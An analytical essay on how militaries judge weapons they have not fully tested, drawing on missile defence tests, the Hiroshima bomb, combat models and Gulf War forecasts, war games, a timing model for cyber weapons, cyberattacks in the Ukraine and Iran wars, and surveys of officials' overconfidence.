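Each test costs $200 million to $300 million. The Missile Defense Agency also wants tests to convince rivals that the system works, which gives it a reason to avoid hard tests that might fail in public. *Missile Defense System*, the fiscal 2025 assessment by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), reports that the interceptors can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures, given the full set of sensors. That year's test of the homeland system against a mock intercontinental missile ended in a simulated intercept.

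Simulation could cover far more situations, but the test office says the models need data from realistic flights. The agency stopped funding a detailed simulation of the whole system in 2024. Novelly (2026) reports in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that a replacement interceptor was still in development in August 2026, after motor problems had delayed it by 18 months.

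### The bomb that worked untested

The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 shows that confidence in a weapon does not always require a full trial. Nobody had exploded a bomb of that kind before. The test in New Mexico three weeks earlier had used a plutonium bomb, in which explosives had to squeeze a metal ball evenly from all sides. The Hiroshima bomb had a simpler design, which fired one piece of uranium down a gun barrel into another. It exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT.

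The designers had much evidence about the parts of the uranium bomb. They had fired the gun many times without bomb-grade uranium, and had measured how neutrons behave in the real material. Early in 1945 they dropped a slug of enriched uranium compound through a hole in a larger assembly, which set off a chain reaction for a fraction of a second. They mainly had not tested the parts together, and the parts interacted in few ways. Pakistan later divided the problem in a similar way for its cold tests. Theory was a better guide to whether the American bomb would explode than to how strongly. In May 1945, planners were still working with yields from 5,000 to 15,000 tons of TNT.

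The same laboratory had planned a plutonium gun bomb based on measurements of tiny samples made in a cyclotron. In 1944 physicists tested plutonium from a reactor, the source for the actual bomb, and found that it gave off far more stray neutrons than the cyclotron samples. The bomb would have blown itself apart before much of the plutonium could react, so the laboratory abandoned the design. The theory of fission was sound in both cases, but the cyclotron samples were not representative of the bomb material.

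Theory can therefore replace a full trial if experiments have confirmed it under the relevant conditions, and engineers have tested the real parts and know how they affect each other. The torpedo designers at Newport also thought they understood their weapon, but they had not tested the real warhead at the real speed. The uranium bomb's designers had the further advantage that nothing the Japanese did could affect whether the uranium would fission. An interceptor's designers cannot assume the same about their weapon, because the enemy chooses the decoys.

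### After the first use

Using a weapon in combat removes the need to argue that a test resembles a battle, but it may not produce a clear measurement of how the weapon performed. On 22 June 2025 American bombers attacked Iran's nuclear sites with the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb designed to reach buried targets. The bomb had been tested in New Mexico, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that this was its first use in combat. Twelve bombs fell on the enrichment plant at Fordow, six down each of two holes, and two on Natanz, according to The War Zone's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator’s Results From Iran Strike Will Inform Its Future*. Published graphics put the bomb's penetration at about 60 metres, but Fordow lay under nearly 90 metres of rock, according to an NPR story carried by WBHM as *Why America’s giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target*.

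General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the bombs hit their intended targets and functioned as designed, but he left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies. The U.S. Air Force's *'Historically Successful' Strike on Iranian Nuclear Site*, which reports his remarks, also states that the raid set Iran back by years. A leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the setback at "a few months" at most (Michigan Public, 2025). The White House disputed that assessment and spoke of "total obliteration". In July a Pentagon spokesman put the setback at one to two years. At that time, the office that had helped create the bomb was still waiting for damage data to learn how well it had worked.

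These officials were partly answering different questions. Caine was describing the bombs, but the length of the setback also depended on how much enriched uranium Iran had moved beforehand and how quickly it chose to rebuild. Iran's engineers could eventually inspect the halls, so some of what outsiders were uncertain about was private information for Iran, although collapsed tunnels may have kept even the engineers from knowing for a while. Trimble, in *How Much Of A Mess Did The MOPs Make?*, called the raid the "ultimate operational test" and warned that the public might not learn the true results for some time.

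Several other weapons had their first reported combat use in 2026. American forces used the LUCAS attack drone against Iran in February (Simkins, 2026, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*) and had launched the Precision Strike Missile by early March (Fletcher, 2026, *US launches Precision Strike Missiles in Iran war in first combat use*). On 12 July, three armed drone boats struck a naval maintenance site at Bandar Abbas (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time*). Havoc Spear, a small cruise missile, followed in September (Harper, 2026, *AFSOC gunship launches new Havoc Spear cruise missiles at targets in Africa*). Defense News' *Ukraine deploys FP-7 tactical ballistic missile in combat for first time* (2026) carried President Zelenskyy's announcement of the FP-7's first combat use on 1 October.

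Most of these accounts come from the side that fired, which has little reason to advertise a miss. They show that the weapons launched, but are much weaker evidence of how often they would hit or how they would perform against stronger defences. Some of the weapons were also newer than others. LUCAS is a copy of Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia had already launched at Ukraine in very large numbers, so planners had a good reference class before its first use.

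Even a long combat record is useful only to people who have access to it. Patriot missile batteries have defended Ukraine for years, but the Pentagon's test office says it lacks access to the Army data it would need to assess them. After Patriot's first war, against Iraq in 1991, the Army initially claimed that Patriot had stopped most of the missiles it engaged. Congress's auditors later found that only about 9% of engagements had the strongest kind of evidence that a warhead was destroyed.

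The first use of a weapon can also change the conditions for the next. Governments with underground plants can now dig deeper or protect their ventilation shafts, just as the victim of a cyberattack can fix the vulnerability it exploited.

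## War games and combat models as a substitute for experience

A weapon test usually involves one weapon and no enemy. To estimate how a whole battle would go, planners use combat models and war games to add the enemy, the other weapons and the commanders' decisions. In a combat model, equations or a computer program calculate each side's losses. In a war game, people play the commanders or governments, and umpires or written rules decide the results of their choices. Many war games use a combat model as part of the rules.

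War games and combat models may both need numbers that nobody has observed. A model needs a loss rate for every weapon, including new ones. A game needs the same figures for its rulings, and someone must also guess what the enemy would do.

### Lanchester's equations

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known combat model in 1914. Suppose armies of *A* and *B* soldiers fight in the open, where every soldier can aim at any enemy. Each soldier in the first army puts *α* enemies out of action per minute, and each soldier in the second puts out *β*. The armies then shrink at these rates:

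d*A*/d*t* = −*βB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*αA*

It follows that *αA*² − *βB*² stays constant during the battle. An army's strength is therefore its soldiers' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number, which is why people call this the square law. If 1,000 soldiers fight 500 equally effective ones until the smaller army is wiped out, the larger army has √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, left, a loss of only 134. The smaller army's soldiers would have to be four times as effective to fight to a draw.

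Suppose the smaller army has an untried weapon that makes its soldiers between two and six times as effective. If they are twice as effective, the larger army wins with 707 soldiers left, but if they are six times as effective, the smaller army wins with 289 left. The equations are exact, but they can't be used to predict the winner without a more precise estimate of the weapon's effectiveness.

The equations may also be wrong. When soldiers fire blindly into an area, a larger army offers more targets, so Lanchester proposed a different formula for this case, the linear law. Under that law, the 1,000 soldiers would lose 500 in beating the 500 equally good ones. Better measurement can correct a wrong loss rate, which is an error of data, but not a wrong formula, which is an error of structure.

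Past battles have not settled which formula to use. According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies combat statistically, the political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks nobody has found empirical support for Lanchester's theory or for the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength.

### The base of sand

American combat models of the 1980s were far more detailed than Lanchester's. Davis and Blumenthal, who had both built such models, argued in *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991) that many of them had little factual basis. They thought the Pentagon focused too much on faster computers and not enough on whether the models were right, and that it spent little on collecting evidence from real combat.

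Sponsors also preferred detailed models, which contain a larger number of uncertain values. If a model multiplies ten factors and each is 20% too high, the result is about six times the correct value. Davis and Blumenthal noted that some models predicted loss rates far above any in history. A separate study, *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns*, found that simulations failed to reproduce important patterns in real casualties.

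Poor models stayed in use partly because military organisations often judged a new model by whether it gave the same answers as the old one faster. Officers who trained on war games came to believe that an offensive fails without a large advantage in numbers, because the models understated the effects of surprise and manoeuvre. When NATO asked in 1989 for the minimum number of divisions that could hold its front, analysts gave answers ranging from 15 to 45.

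In 1975 John Stockfisch of RAND called for moving talent from model building to empirical work, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017). In 1980 the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, described the scientific understanding of conventional war as relatively primitive.

Davis and Blumenthal wanted to keep using models. They pointed out that the raw ratio of forces does not explain who won past battles, but that the results make sense once a model allows for terrain, preparation and training. But analysts may not know some of these values before a war, so a model that fits past battles well can still predict new ones badly.

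### Forecasting the Gulf War

Davis and Blumenthal finished their paper in mid-February 1991, while an American-led coalition was bombing Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait. The ground attack began on 24 February and lasted about four days. It was an unusually good test of the models because several analysts had published casualty forecasts.

The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) sets out the main forecasts. The Pentagon's reported figures apparently came from computer models used in its war games. Barry Posen, a political scientist, started from loss rates in Normandy in 1944 and in Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used his own mathematical model. John Mearsheimer, another political scientist, compared the quality of the two armies without a formal model. Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel whose company was the institute's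 forerunner, used a model based on data from past battles and gave his figures in *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts* (1991).

| Forecast | Method | US killed and wounded | US killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, as reported | Computer models | 20,000–30,000 | Not given |
| Posen | Loss rates from earlier wars | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the lower case |
| Epstein | Mathematical model | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
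| Dupuy | Model based on past battles | 5,759 | 1,154 |
| Mearsheimer | Judgement of the two armies | Not given | Under 1,000 |
| **Outcome** | | **615** | **148** |

Newspapers praised Mearsheimer's accuracy. He had judged the difference in quality well, but his prediction of "under 1,000" deaths would have been correct for any number from 0 to 999.

In mid-February 1991, the Army was still forecasting 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020) describes the look-up tables its planners used, which were based on earlier wars and gave daily losses as a percentage of strength. A division attacking a fortified zone was expected to lose 6.3% on the first day. For a division of 15,000, that is 945 people, more than the whole American force lost in the war.

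Some of the errors came from bad data, much of which better intelligence could have corrected. Dupuy assumed that Iraq had 480,000 troops in the area. A later US Air Force survey found no more than 336,000, of whom perhaps 200,000 to 220,000 remained when the ground attack began, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016). Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, explains that many Iraqi soldiers had gone home on leave and never returned. The US government had also banned reconnaissance flights over Iraq and Kuwait before the war, for fear of starting it too early.

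After the war, Dupuy reran his model with new assumptions about the bombing, surprise and the quality of the Iraqi army, and it gave 496 casualties for the ground war. He put the actual number at 423, but his own figures for killed and wounded add up to 463, so the new estimate was 7% too high. This is weak evidence for the model, because Dupuy already knew the result when he chose the new assumptions, and he did not publish the calculation.

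The models also had structural errors. Epstein's model assumed that the Iraqis would fight. "If the war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply," he said afterwards in the Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday for War Forecasts* (1991). Forecasts of the air campaign were much more accurate. Aspin's *The Military Option* (January 1991) reported that analysts expected the coalition to control the air within one to a few days, and it quickly did. According to Government Executive's *Pentagon war game simulations grow more complex* (2001), computers could calculate whether a stealth aircraft would evade Iraqi radar, but not whether Iraqi soldiers would surrender.

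Scholars disagree about how much of the outcome Iraqi surrenders explain. Mueller thinks the Iraqis had little or no intention of fighting. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) replies that although the conscripts at the border gave up quickly, the crews of at least 600 Iraqi tanks fought back. At the Battle of 73 Easting, American cavalry destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. Biddle refought the battle in a simulation, varying the mistakes the Iraqis made.

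| Iraqi positions | Warning of the attack | Simulated US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, as in the real battle | None, as in the real battle | 2 |
| Good | None | 5 |
| Poor | Yes | About 2 |
| Good | Yes | Almost 50 |

Correcting one mistake barely helped the Iraqis, but correcting both changed the battle. A model that added the separate effects would have predicted about five American losses with both mistakes corrected. Biddle concludes that advanced weapons mainly make an enemy's mistakes more damaging. But his evidence comes partly from another combat model, and he accepts that simulation is not reality. The simulation is better evidence that simple addition can fail than that the Americans would really have suffered 50 losses.

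The outcome did not test every forecast fairly. The Dupuy Institute thinks the early Pentagon figures probably assumed a frontal attack by a single Army corps. Concern about casualties was one reason that President George H. W. Bush approved a larger attack around the Iraqi flank. So nobody knows how many Americans would have died under the original plan, and the forecasts may have helped improve that plan even if they were wrong.

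The scholars' forecasts were still useful to anyone deciding whether to go to war. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* notes that nearly all the scholars correctly predicted a short, decisive war with far fewer American casualties than in Korea or Vietnam.

Before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Brookings' *Overthrowing Saddam* estimated that about 100 to 5,000 Americans would die, based partly on scaling up American losses in Panama in 1989 and Somalia in 1993. About 140 Americans died in the invasion, which was within the range. *Overthrowing Saddam* also warned that keeping the peace might be a greater concern than winning the war, but ruled out a quagmire "under even the worst of circumstances". More than 4,000 Americans died in the years of fighting that followed.

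### War games before and during the Pacific war

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College played more than a hundred games simulating campaigns against Japan. Admiral Nimitz, a former student, later said that because of the games, nothing in the Pacific war surprised the Navy except the kamikazes, pilots who deliberately crashed their planes into ships.

The games did help expose a bad plan. Players who rushed the fleet across the Pacific to save the Philippines tended to arrive with damaged ships and no base for repairs. In *Winning a Future War* (2017), the historian Norman Friedman credits the games with helping to turn the Navy towards a slower advance that captured bases along the way, which is how it fought much of the war.

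But Nimitz exaggerated. The long range of Japan's Type 93 torpedo surprised the Americans, who lost several cruisers to it in 1942. The games could not have revealed the faults in the Mark 14 torpedo either, because the rules of a game determine how well its torpedoes work.

The most famous failure of a war game is Japan's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway, in May 1942. When dice gave American land-based bombers nine hits on the Japanese carriers, the chief umpire, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, cut the number to three. One carrier still sank, but he later let it return to the game. Japan lost four carriers in the battle a month later, and in the popular version of the story, Ugaki had cheated to avoid an accurate warning.

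In the real battle, land-based aircraft hit none of the carriers, so three hits was closer to the truth than nine. Dive-bombers from American carriers destroyed all four. A better warning than the dice came when someone at the game asked what the Japanese commander, Chūichi Nagumo, would do if American carriers appeared on his flank while he was attacking Midway. His staff had no clear answer. Nagumo kept aircraft in reserve with anti-ship weapons, but on the morning of the battle, before he knew that American carriers were near, he ordered crews to rearm those aircraft for another attack on the island.

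Much of the story of the game comes from a book by the Japanese officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that the book is unreliable about other parts of the battle, so details in its account of the game may also be unreliable.

Leaders can also dismiss a game's conclusion. In the summer of 1941, young officials and officers at Japan's Total War Research Institute played the part of a cabinet and concluded that Japan would lose a long war with the United States. By participants' accounts, the war minister, Hideki Tojo, replied that this was only a desk exercise and cited the precedent of the 1904 war with Russia, which Japan had won without expecting to. Economists and naval officers had given warnings similar to the game's, so its conclusion was less unusual than popular accounts suggest.

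### What an opponent can think of

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped develop crisis games during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them, however carefully they analyse a problem. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) traces the remark to his 1987 essay on why games are useful. In a game, an opposing player may think of something the planner missed and has a reason to try it.

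A war game has an advantage over a combat model because the opposing player can try a kind of action that the designers left out. A model can only combine its existing assumptions, though sometimes in surprising ways. But the player's imagination is also limited. American officers playing Japan did not think of the kamikazes, and an Inca officer playing Pizarro in 1532 could hardly have invented a cavalry charge, having never seen one.

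Players can also learn general lessons that a game was not designed to test. One participant in Cold War crisis games told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that a quick response often mattered more than a large one. He or she said a platoon might be enough within 24 hours, but a later response would need a company. The lesson is plausible, but it depends on whether the people playing the Soviet Union reacted as Soviet leaders would have.

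### Playing the same game many times

A single game shows one possible outcome, and different players might have produced another. Researchers can learn more by running the same game with many groups. If 14 of 20 groups escalate, the 95% interval for the share of similar groups that would do so is about 46% to 88%. Researchers can also change one fact for half of the groups, as a later experiment on nuclear command systems did, and see whether the players behave differently. AI players let researchers repeat a game thousands of times.

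Repeating a war game can show how a certain kind of player reasons and which plans such players can defeat. More games can't reveal how an untried weapon would perform, because the designers chose its hit rate. Extra runs of a simulator have the same limit.

Planners can still find out how much the unknown hit rate matters by playing some games with a rate of 20% and others with 80%. If the same plan works at both rates, they have less need to know the true one. If it works only at 80%, they know to test the hit rate before relying on the plan.

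## Cyber operations: the wartime record and the pressure to use them early

A cyber weapon is much harder to test than a missile, whose hit rate planners can estimate by firing a few. It is a piece of code or a method of access that exploits a flaw in a particular target's computers, and whether it works depends on which software the target is running that day and how its engineers have set up the network. Attackers can practise on a copy, as the makers of the Stuxnet worm reportedly did with centrifuges like Iran's, but the target may have changed since they last saw it.

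Attackers also cannot safely show the weapon to a rival, because a country that learns of a flaw in its air-defence software can repair it. A missile, by contrast, remains a threat after a rival has watched it fly 200 km. Some states choose to be vague about their arsenals, but the owner of a cyber weapon has little choice. Often neither side knows whether the weapon would work today, because the target does not know about the flaw and the owner may not know about recent changes to the network. Sharing this information would resolve the uncertainty, but it would also allow the target to remove the flaw.

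### When to use a weapon that may expire

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes each weapon by two probabilities. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work a year from now if the owner leaves it unused. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work a year from now if the owner uses it today.

Let *s* be the stakes, meaning what the owner would gain by using the weapon this year. Let *V* be the weapon's expected value before the owner learns the year's stakes, and let *w* be a discount of, say, 0.9 on anything that comes a year later. Using the weapon now is worth *s* + *wSV*, and waiting is worth *wPV*. The owner should therefore use it when

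*s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The right-hand side is the future value that the owner expects to lose by using the weapon.

To find *V*, suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and call the threshold *T*. The owner can always get *wPV* by waiting. In years when the stakes exceed *T*, using the weapon adds the difference, *s* − *T*, which averages (1 − *T*)²/2 over all years. So

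*V* = *wPV* + (1 − *T*)²/2, where *T* = *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The table solves these equations for *w* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.2.

| Persistence | Value of the weapon | Threshold | Chance of use in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 77% |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0 | 100% |

The owner of a cyber weapon that will probably expire faces use-it-or-lose-it pressure and should use it even in a minor quarrel. Higher stealth also lowers the threshold for using a weapon, because the weapon is more likely to survive its first use. The threshold is higher when very high stakes arise only rarely, so an attacker may save its best weapons for years. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what happens in quiet times.

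The rule assumes that the owner knows *P*. Suppose the owner knows only that *P* lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and this year's stakes are 0.25. The owner should wait if *P* is 0.8 but attack if it is 0.4. A planner who cautiously assumes the shortest lifespan for the weapon will therefore attack the rival.

Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that over three years, other people rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws found in two popular web browsers, which puts *P* close to 1 for a single flaw. But a weapon may need several flaws at once. If it needs four, and each independently has an 80% chance of lasting the year, *P* is only 0.41. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, used four previously unknown flaws and went undetected for 17 months. In the model, low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favoured using it early. The worm disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges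 and delayed Iran by perhaps six months.

That fits the rule, but Axelrod and Iliev estimated the weapon's persistence after the event. They also found a case that did not fit. In 2010 China cut off rare-earth exports to Japan over the arrest of a fishing captain. The captain went free, but other countries then invested in their own supplies, so China had used up a lasting source of pressure on a minor dispute.

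### Cyberattacks in Russia's war on Ukraine

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Western observers expected all-out cyberattacks, according to the Atlantic Council (2025). Kostyuk and Gartzke (2022), in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion*, report that some experts thought cyberattacks would open the invasion and break Ukraine's will to fight, while others thought Russia might use them instead of invading. Both groups could point to precedents. Russian hackers had cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and in 2017 their NotPetya malware destroyed data around the world.

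Before the invasion, Maschmeyer and Kostyuk drew the opposite conclusion from the same record in *There is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'*, published in War on the Rocks. They pointed out that Russia had experimented on Ukraine for eight years without achieving much, and asked why it was going to the expense of massing troops if cyberattacks were so powerful. They looked at what all the attacks had achieved, while the other forecasters had extrapolated from the most damaging ones.

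An hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, hackers from Russian military intelligence attacked the satellite internet company Viasat. They overwrote data in its customers' modems and cut off several thousand users in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. A senior Ukrainian cyber official first described "a really huge loss in communications", then said that the army had used Viasat only as a backup and suffered no military harm. Yet Ukrainian commanders near Kyiv recalled losing their links to front-line troops, which they blamed on jamming. Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, thinks it plausible that the loss of Viasat made this worse. If so, the soldiers who lost contact might not have known that a cyberattack had contributed.

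Russia also used malware to delete data at many Ukrainian organisations. Microsoft counted 22 victims in the first week of the war, about three attacks a week over the next five weeks, and about one a week from mid-April to late June. In some weeks Russia was also firing hundreds of missiles. Microsoft reported only "limited operational impact" from the malware. Lawfare's *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* identifies later exceptions, including sabotage of the power grid in 2022 and a "catastrophic" outage at the phone company Kyivstar in 2023.

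Kostyuk and Gartzke think Russia saw little advantage in doing more. In their statistical study of rival states from 2000 to 2010, governments mostly ran cyber and military campaigns separately. Hackers need a long time to find a way into a network and must often start again after an attack, so they struggle to keep to an army's timetable. Russia could also gain more by listening in on Ukrainian networks than by disabling them, and its own troops used those networks to communicate. Russia needed its best weapons most in the first weeks, when its offensive was failing, so Kostyuk and Gartzke reject the idea that it was saving them.

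Bateman puts more weight on the limits Russia faced. Its hackers could apparently keep up a wartime pace for only a few weeks, its commanders used intelligence poorly, and Ukraine had exceptional help from foreign governments and technology companies. Maschmeyer's other work offers an explanation that would apply to any country, which is that hackers who work faster or try to do more damage are more likely to alert the victim or lose control of the effects.

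The opening attacks favour Bateman's account. Two NATO officials estimated that Russia used more destructive malware on the day of the invasion than the world's other cyber powers combined usually use in a year. A government that saw little point in such attacks is unlikely to have used so much. Kostyuk and Gartzke better explain why Russia left most of Ukraine's internet running afterwards.

The timing rule also predicts this early surge, because at the start of a war the stakes are high and defenders are about to become more alert. But a small stockpile or a plan for a short war would produce the same surge. The data have gaps too, because Ukraine wants to look resilient, Microsoft sells security and Viasat has a reputation to protect.

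### Claims and effects in 2025 and 2026

American officials have since claimed successes for US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, in the 2025 strikes on Iran, the 2026 raid on Caracas and the 2026 war with Iran. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) covers the first two operations, and Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026) covers the third.

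| Operation | What US officials claimed | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | A cyberattack helped stop Iran from firing missiles at American aircraft | The aircraft returned safely, but Israel had been bombing Iran's air defences for over a week |
| Raid to capture Venezuela's president, January 2026 | Cyber operations cut off power in Caracas and disrupted radar and radios | Parts of Caracas went dark and the raid succeeded, but Venezuela's power system was already decaying |
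| Attack on Iran, from 28 February 2026 | Space and cyber operations left Iran unable "to see, coordinate or respond effectively" | Iran struck back at American bases in four countries |

The last claim cannot be true of the whole Iranian military, though the operations may have weakened or delayed its response. In all three cases, cyberattacks accompanied bombing, jamming or commandos, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cyberattacks contributed. Such claims are fairly new, and Lawfare calls President Trump's decision to take credit for the Caracas blackout unprecedented. A government that takes credit can build its reputation without revealing the flaw it used, but its rivals cannot check the claim.

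Some effects are easier to confirm. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* notes that a group called Predatory Sparrow attacked Iran's financial system in June 2025. Outsiders could watch about $90 million leave the exchange Nobitex because cryptocurrency transactions are public. The Jerusalem Post's *Homeland Security chief* reports that in November 2026 the US homeland security secretary testified that Iranian attacks on American infrastructure had mostly caused limited, local disruption. Officials denied that a series of large American outages that month were attacks.

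Cyber espionage may have mattered more than disruption. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, cites a Financial Times report that Israel was monitoring nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras. The monitoring helped confirm that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be at his compound, where an Israeli strike killed him. The newspaper's sources also said a cyber operation had disrupted nearby phones so that his guards could not receive a warning.

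About four hours into the attack, Iran shut down its internet. Uren doubts that cyberattacks were the only reason, but suggests that successful cyberattacks may encourage victims to disconnect. If so, the start of a war can lower the persistence of many cyber weapons at once, which gives attackers a reason to use them together in the first hours. Former operators nonetheless told Breaking Defense (2026) that they expected the United States to save some capabilities for specific moments later in the war.

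Iran and Venezuela were also much weaker than the United States. Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy scholar, told The Record that she would not generalise from them to a conflict with China.

### A way into the enemy's nuclear command

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure would be most dangerous if a state could disable the system through which a rival's leaders order a nuclear launch. There is no public record of such attacks, so *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game. Its 580 players, divided into 115 teams, had military, government, business and academic backgrounds.

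Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour takes over a border region. In the second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit against the neighbour's nuclear command, a vulnerability in the team's own command, both or neither. They told teams that the exploit would probably succeed and would block nuclear launches, but that nobody knew how long the effect or the access would last. They described the vulnerability in nearly the same words.

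| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

These figures imply that about nine teams used nuclear weapons. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all nine would be among the half that had it would be well under 1%. The gap between 21% and 11% amounts to only about three teams and could easily be due to chance.

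Many players with only a vulnerability said it had made them more restrained because they doubted their own weapons would launch. But some teams responded by automating launches or letting lower commanders order them. Such steps ease the fear of losing control of the weapons but make accidental nuclear war more likely.

Teams with the exploit behaved roughly as the timing rule suggests. Among teams that had the exploit but no vulnerability, 45% used the exploit in the first scenario and 82% in the second, when the stakes were higher. Having the exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 included a cyberattack on nuclear command, and 19 of the 39 combined it with other means, such as air strikes.

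Schneider and colleagues conclude that misplaced confidence was more dangerous than fear. Using the exploit is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the researchers had told players that it would probably work. Better evidence is that, in the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans, with no information about whether it existed.

The teams never saw an exploit fail because no opponent responded to their moves. The researchers had also made the exploit more powerful than most real ones would be. Schneider (2026) argues that the effect of a real attack would depend on the structure of the network, and that highly centralised command systems can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

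### How AI changes the life of a cyber weapon

Axelrod and Iliev predicted that if more people searched for software flaws, each cyber weapon would be less likely to remain usable if saved for later, and its owner would use it sooner. AI systems can now do much of that searching and some of the repair work. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them.

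Finding a flaw protects a target only once someone installs the patch. In one study that Axelrod and Iliev cite, about 30% of publicly known flaws still had no patch after a month. Persistence should therefore fall fastest for weapons aimed at well-maintained software. It may fall much less for weapons aimed at power stations or military equipment, whose owners often cannot shut them down for an update.

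Faster repair also reduces stealth, which raises the threshold and encourages the owner to wait. The earlier weapon had a persistence of 0.8, a stealth of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.38. If AI helps defenders only after an attack, so that stealth drops to 0, the threshold rises to 0.43 because the owner can use the weapon only once. If AI only finds flaws before an attack and cuts persistence to 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.11. With both changes, the threshold is 0.19. So in this example AI increases the pressure to attack early, unless it helps defenders much more after an attack than before one.

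AI also helps attackers. A government that can quickly replace a weapon loses less by using it, so it has less reason to save it for a major war. Uren cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that intruders now take about half an hour on average to move from their first foothold to another part of a network, down from almost 100 minutes in 2021. He attributes the drop partly to AI. Greater speed could weaken one of the reasons Kostyuk and Gartzke give for why cyberattacks rarely support armies, though breaking into a well-defended military network may still take months.

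The pressure to use cyber weapons early may be greatest while defenders are first adopting AI. Suppose half of a government's weapons rely on shallow flaws, which have a 10% chance of surviving a year of AI searches, and half rely on deep flaws, which have a 90% chance. On average, a weapon has a 50% chance of surviving the first year. By the second year most of the shallow flaws have gone, and the remaining weapons have an average 82% chance of surviving another year. A government that waited would then have fewer weapons but less reason to hurry. During the first year, though, it may not know which of its flaws are deep, and improvements in defenders' search tools could make a deep flaw shallow.

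## Experiments and surveys on human confidence under uncertainty

A government deciding whether to use a cyber weapon before it expires relies on an estimate of how long the weapon will last. A single estimate is hard to judge, because an official who gives something a 70% chance and turns out wrong may just have been unlucky, but luck averages out over many judgments. Officials are well calibrated if about 70% of the statements they rate at 70% are true. Psychologists have measured calibration in students for decades, and researchers have recently done the same with people who work in national security.

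### Officials who were 90% sure

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected the largest public set of such judgments for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. He surveyed 1,894 officers and civilian officials at four military education institutions in North America and Europe between 2015 and 2023. Each person read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. They made 63,130 judgments in all, most in percentages and some in words.

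| Officials' judgment | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 10% chance | 32% |
| 80% chance | 55% |
| 90% chance | 57% |
| 95% chance | 62% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |

When officials were completely certain, giving a chance of 0 or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Statements the officials thought more likely were true more often, so the officials did have some relevant knowledge. But their overconfidence reduced their accuracy more than this knowledge improved it. Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time scores 0.354 on average, while someone who says 57% scores 0.245. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.250. The average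 official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials did worse than 0.250. Members of the public who took one of the surveys online were about as overconfident.

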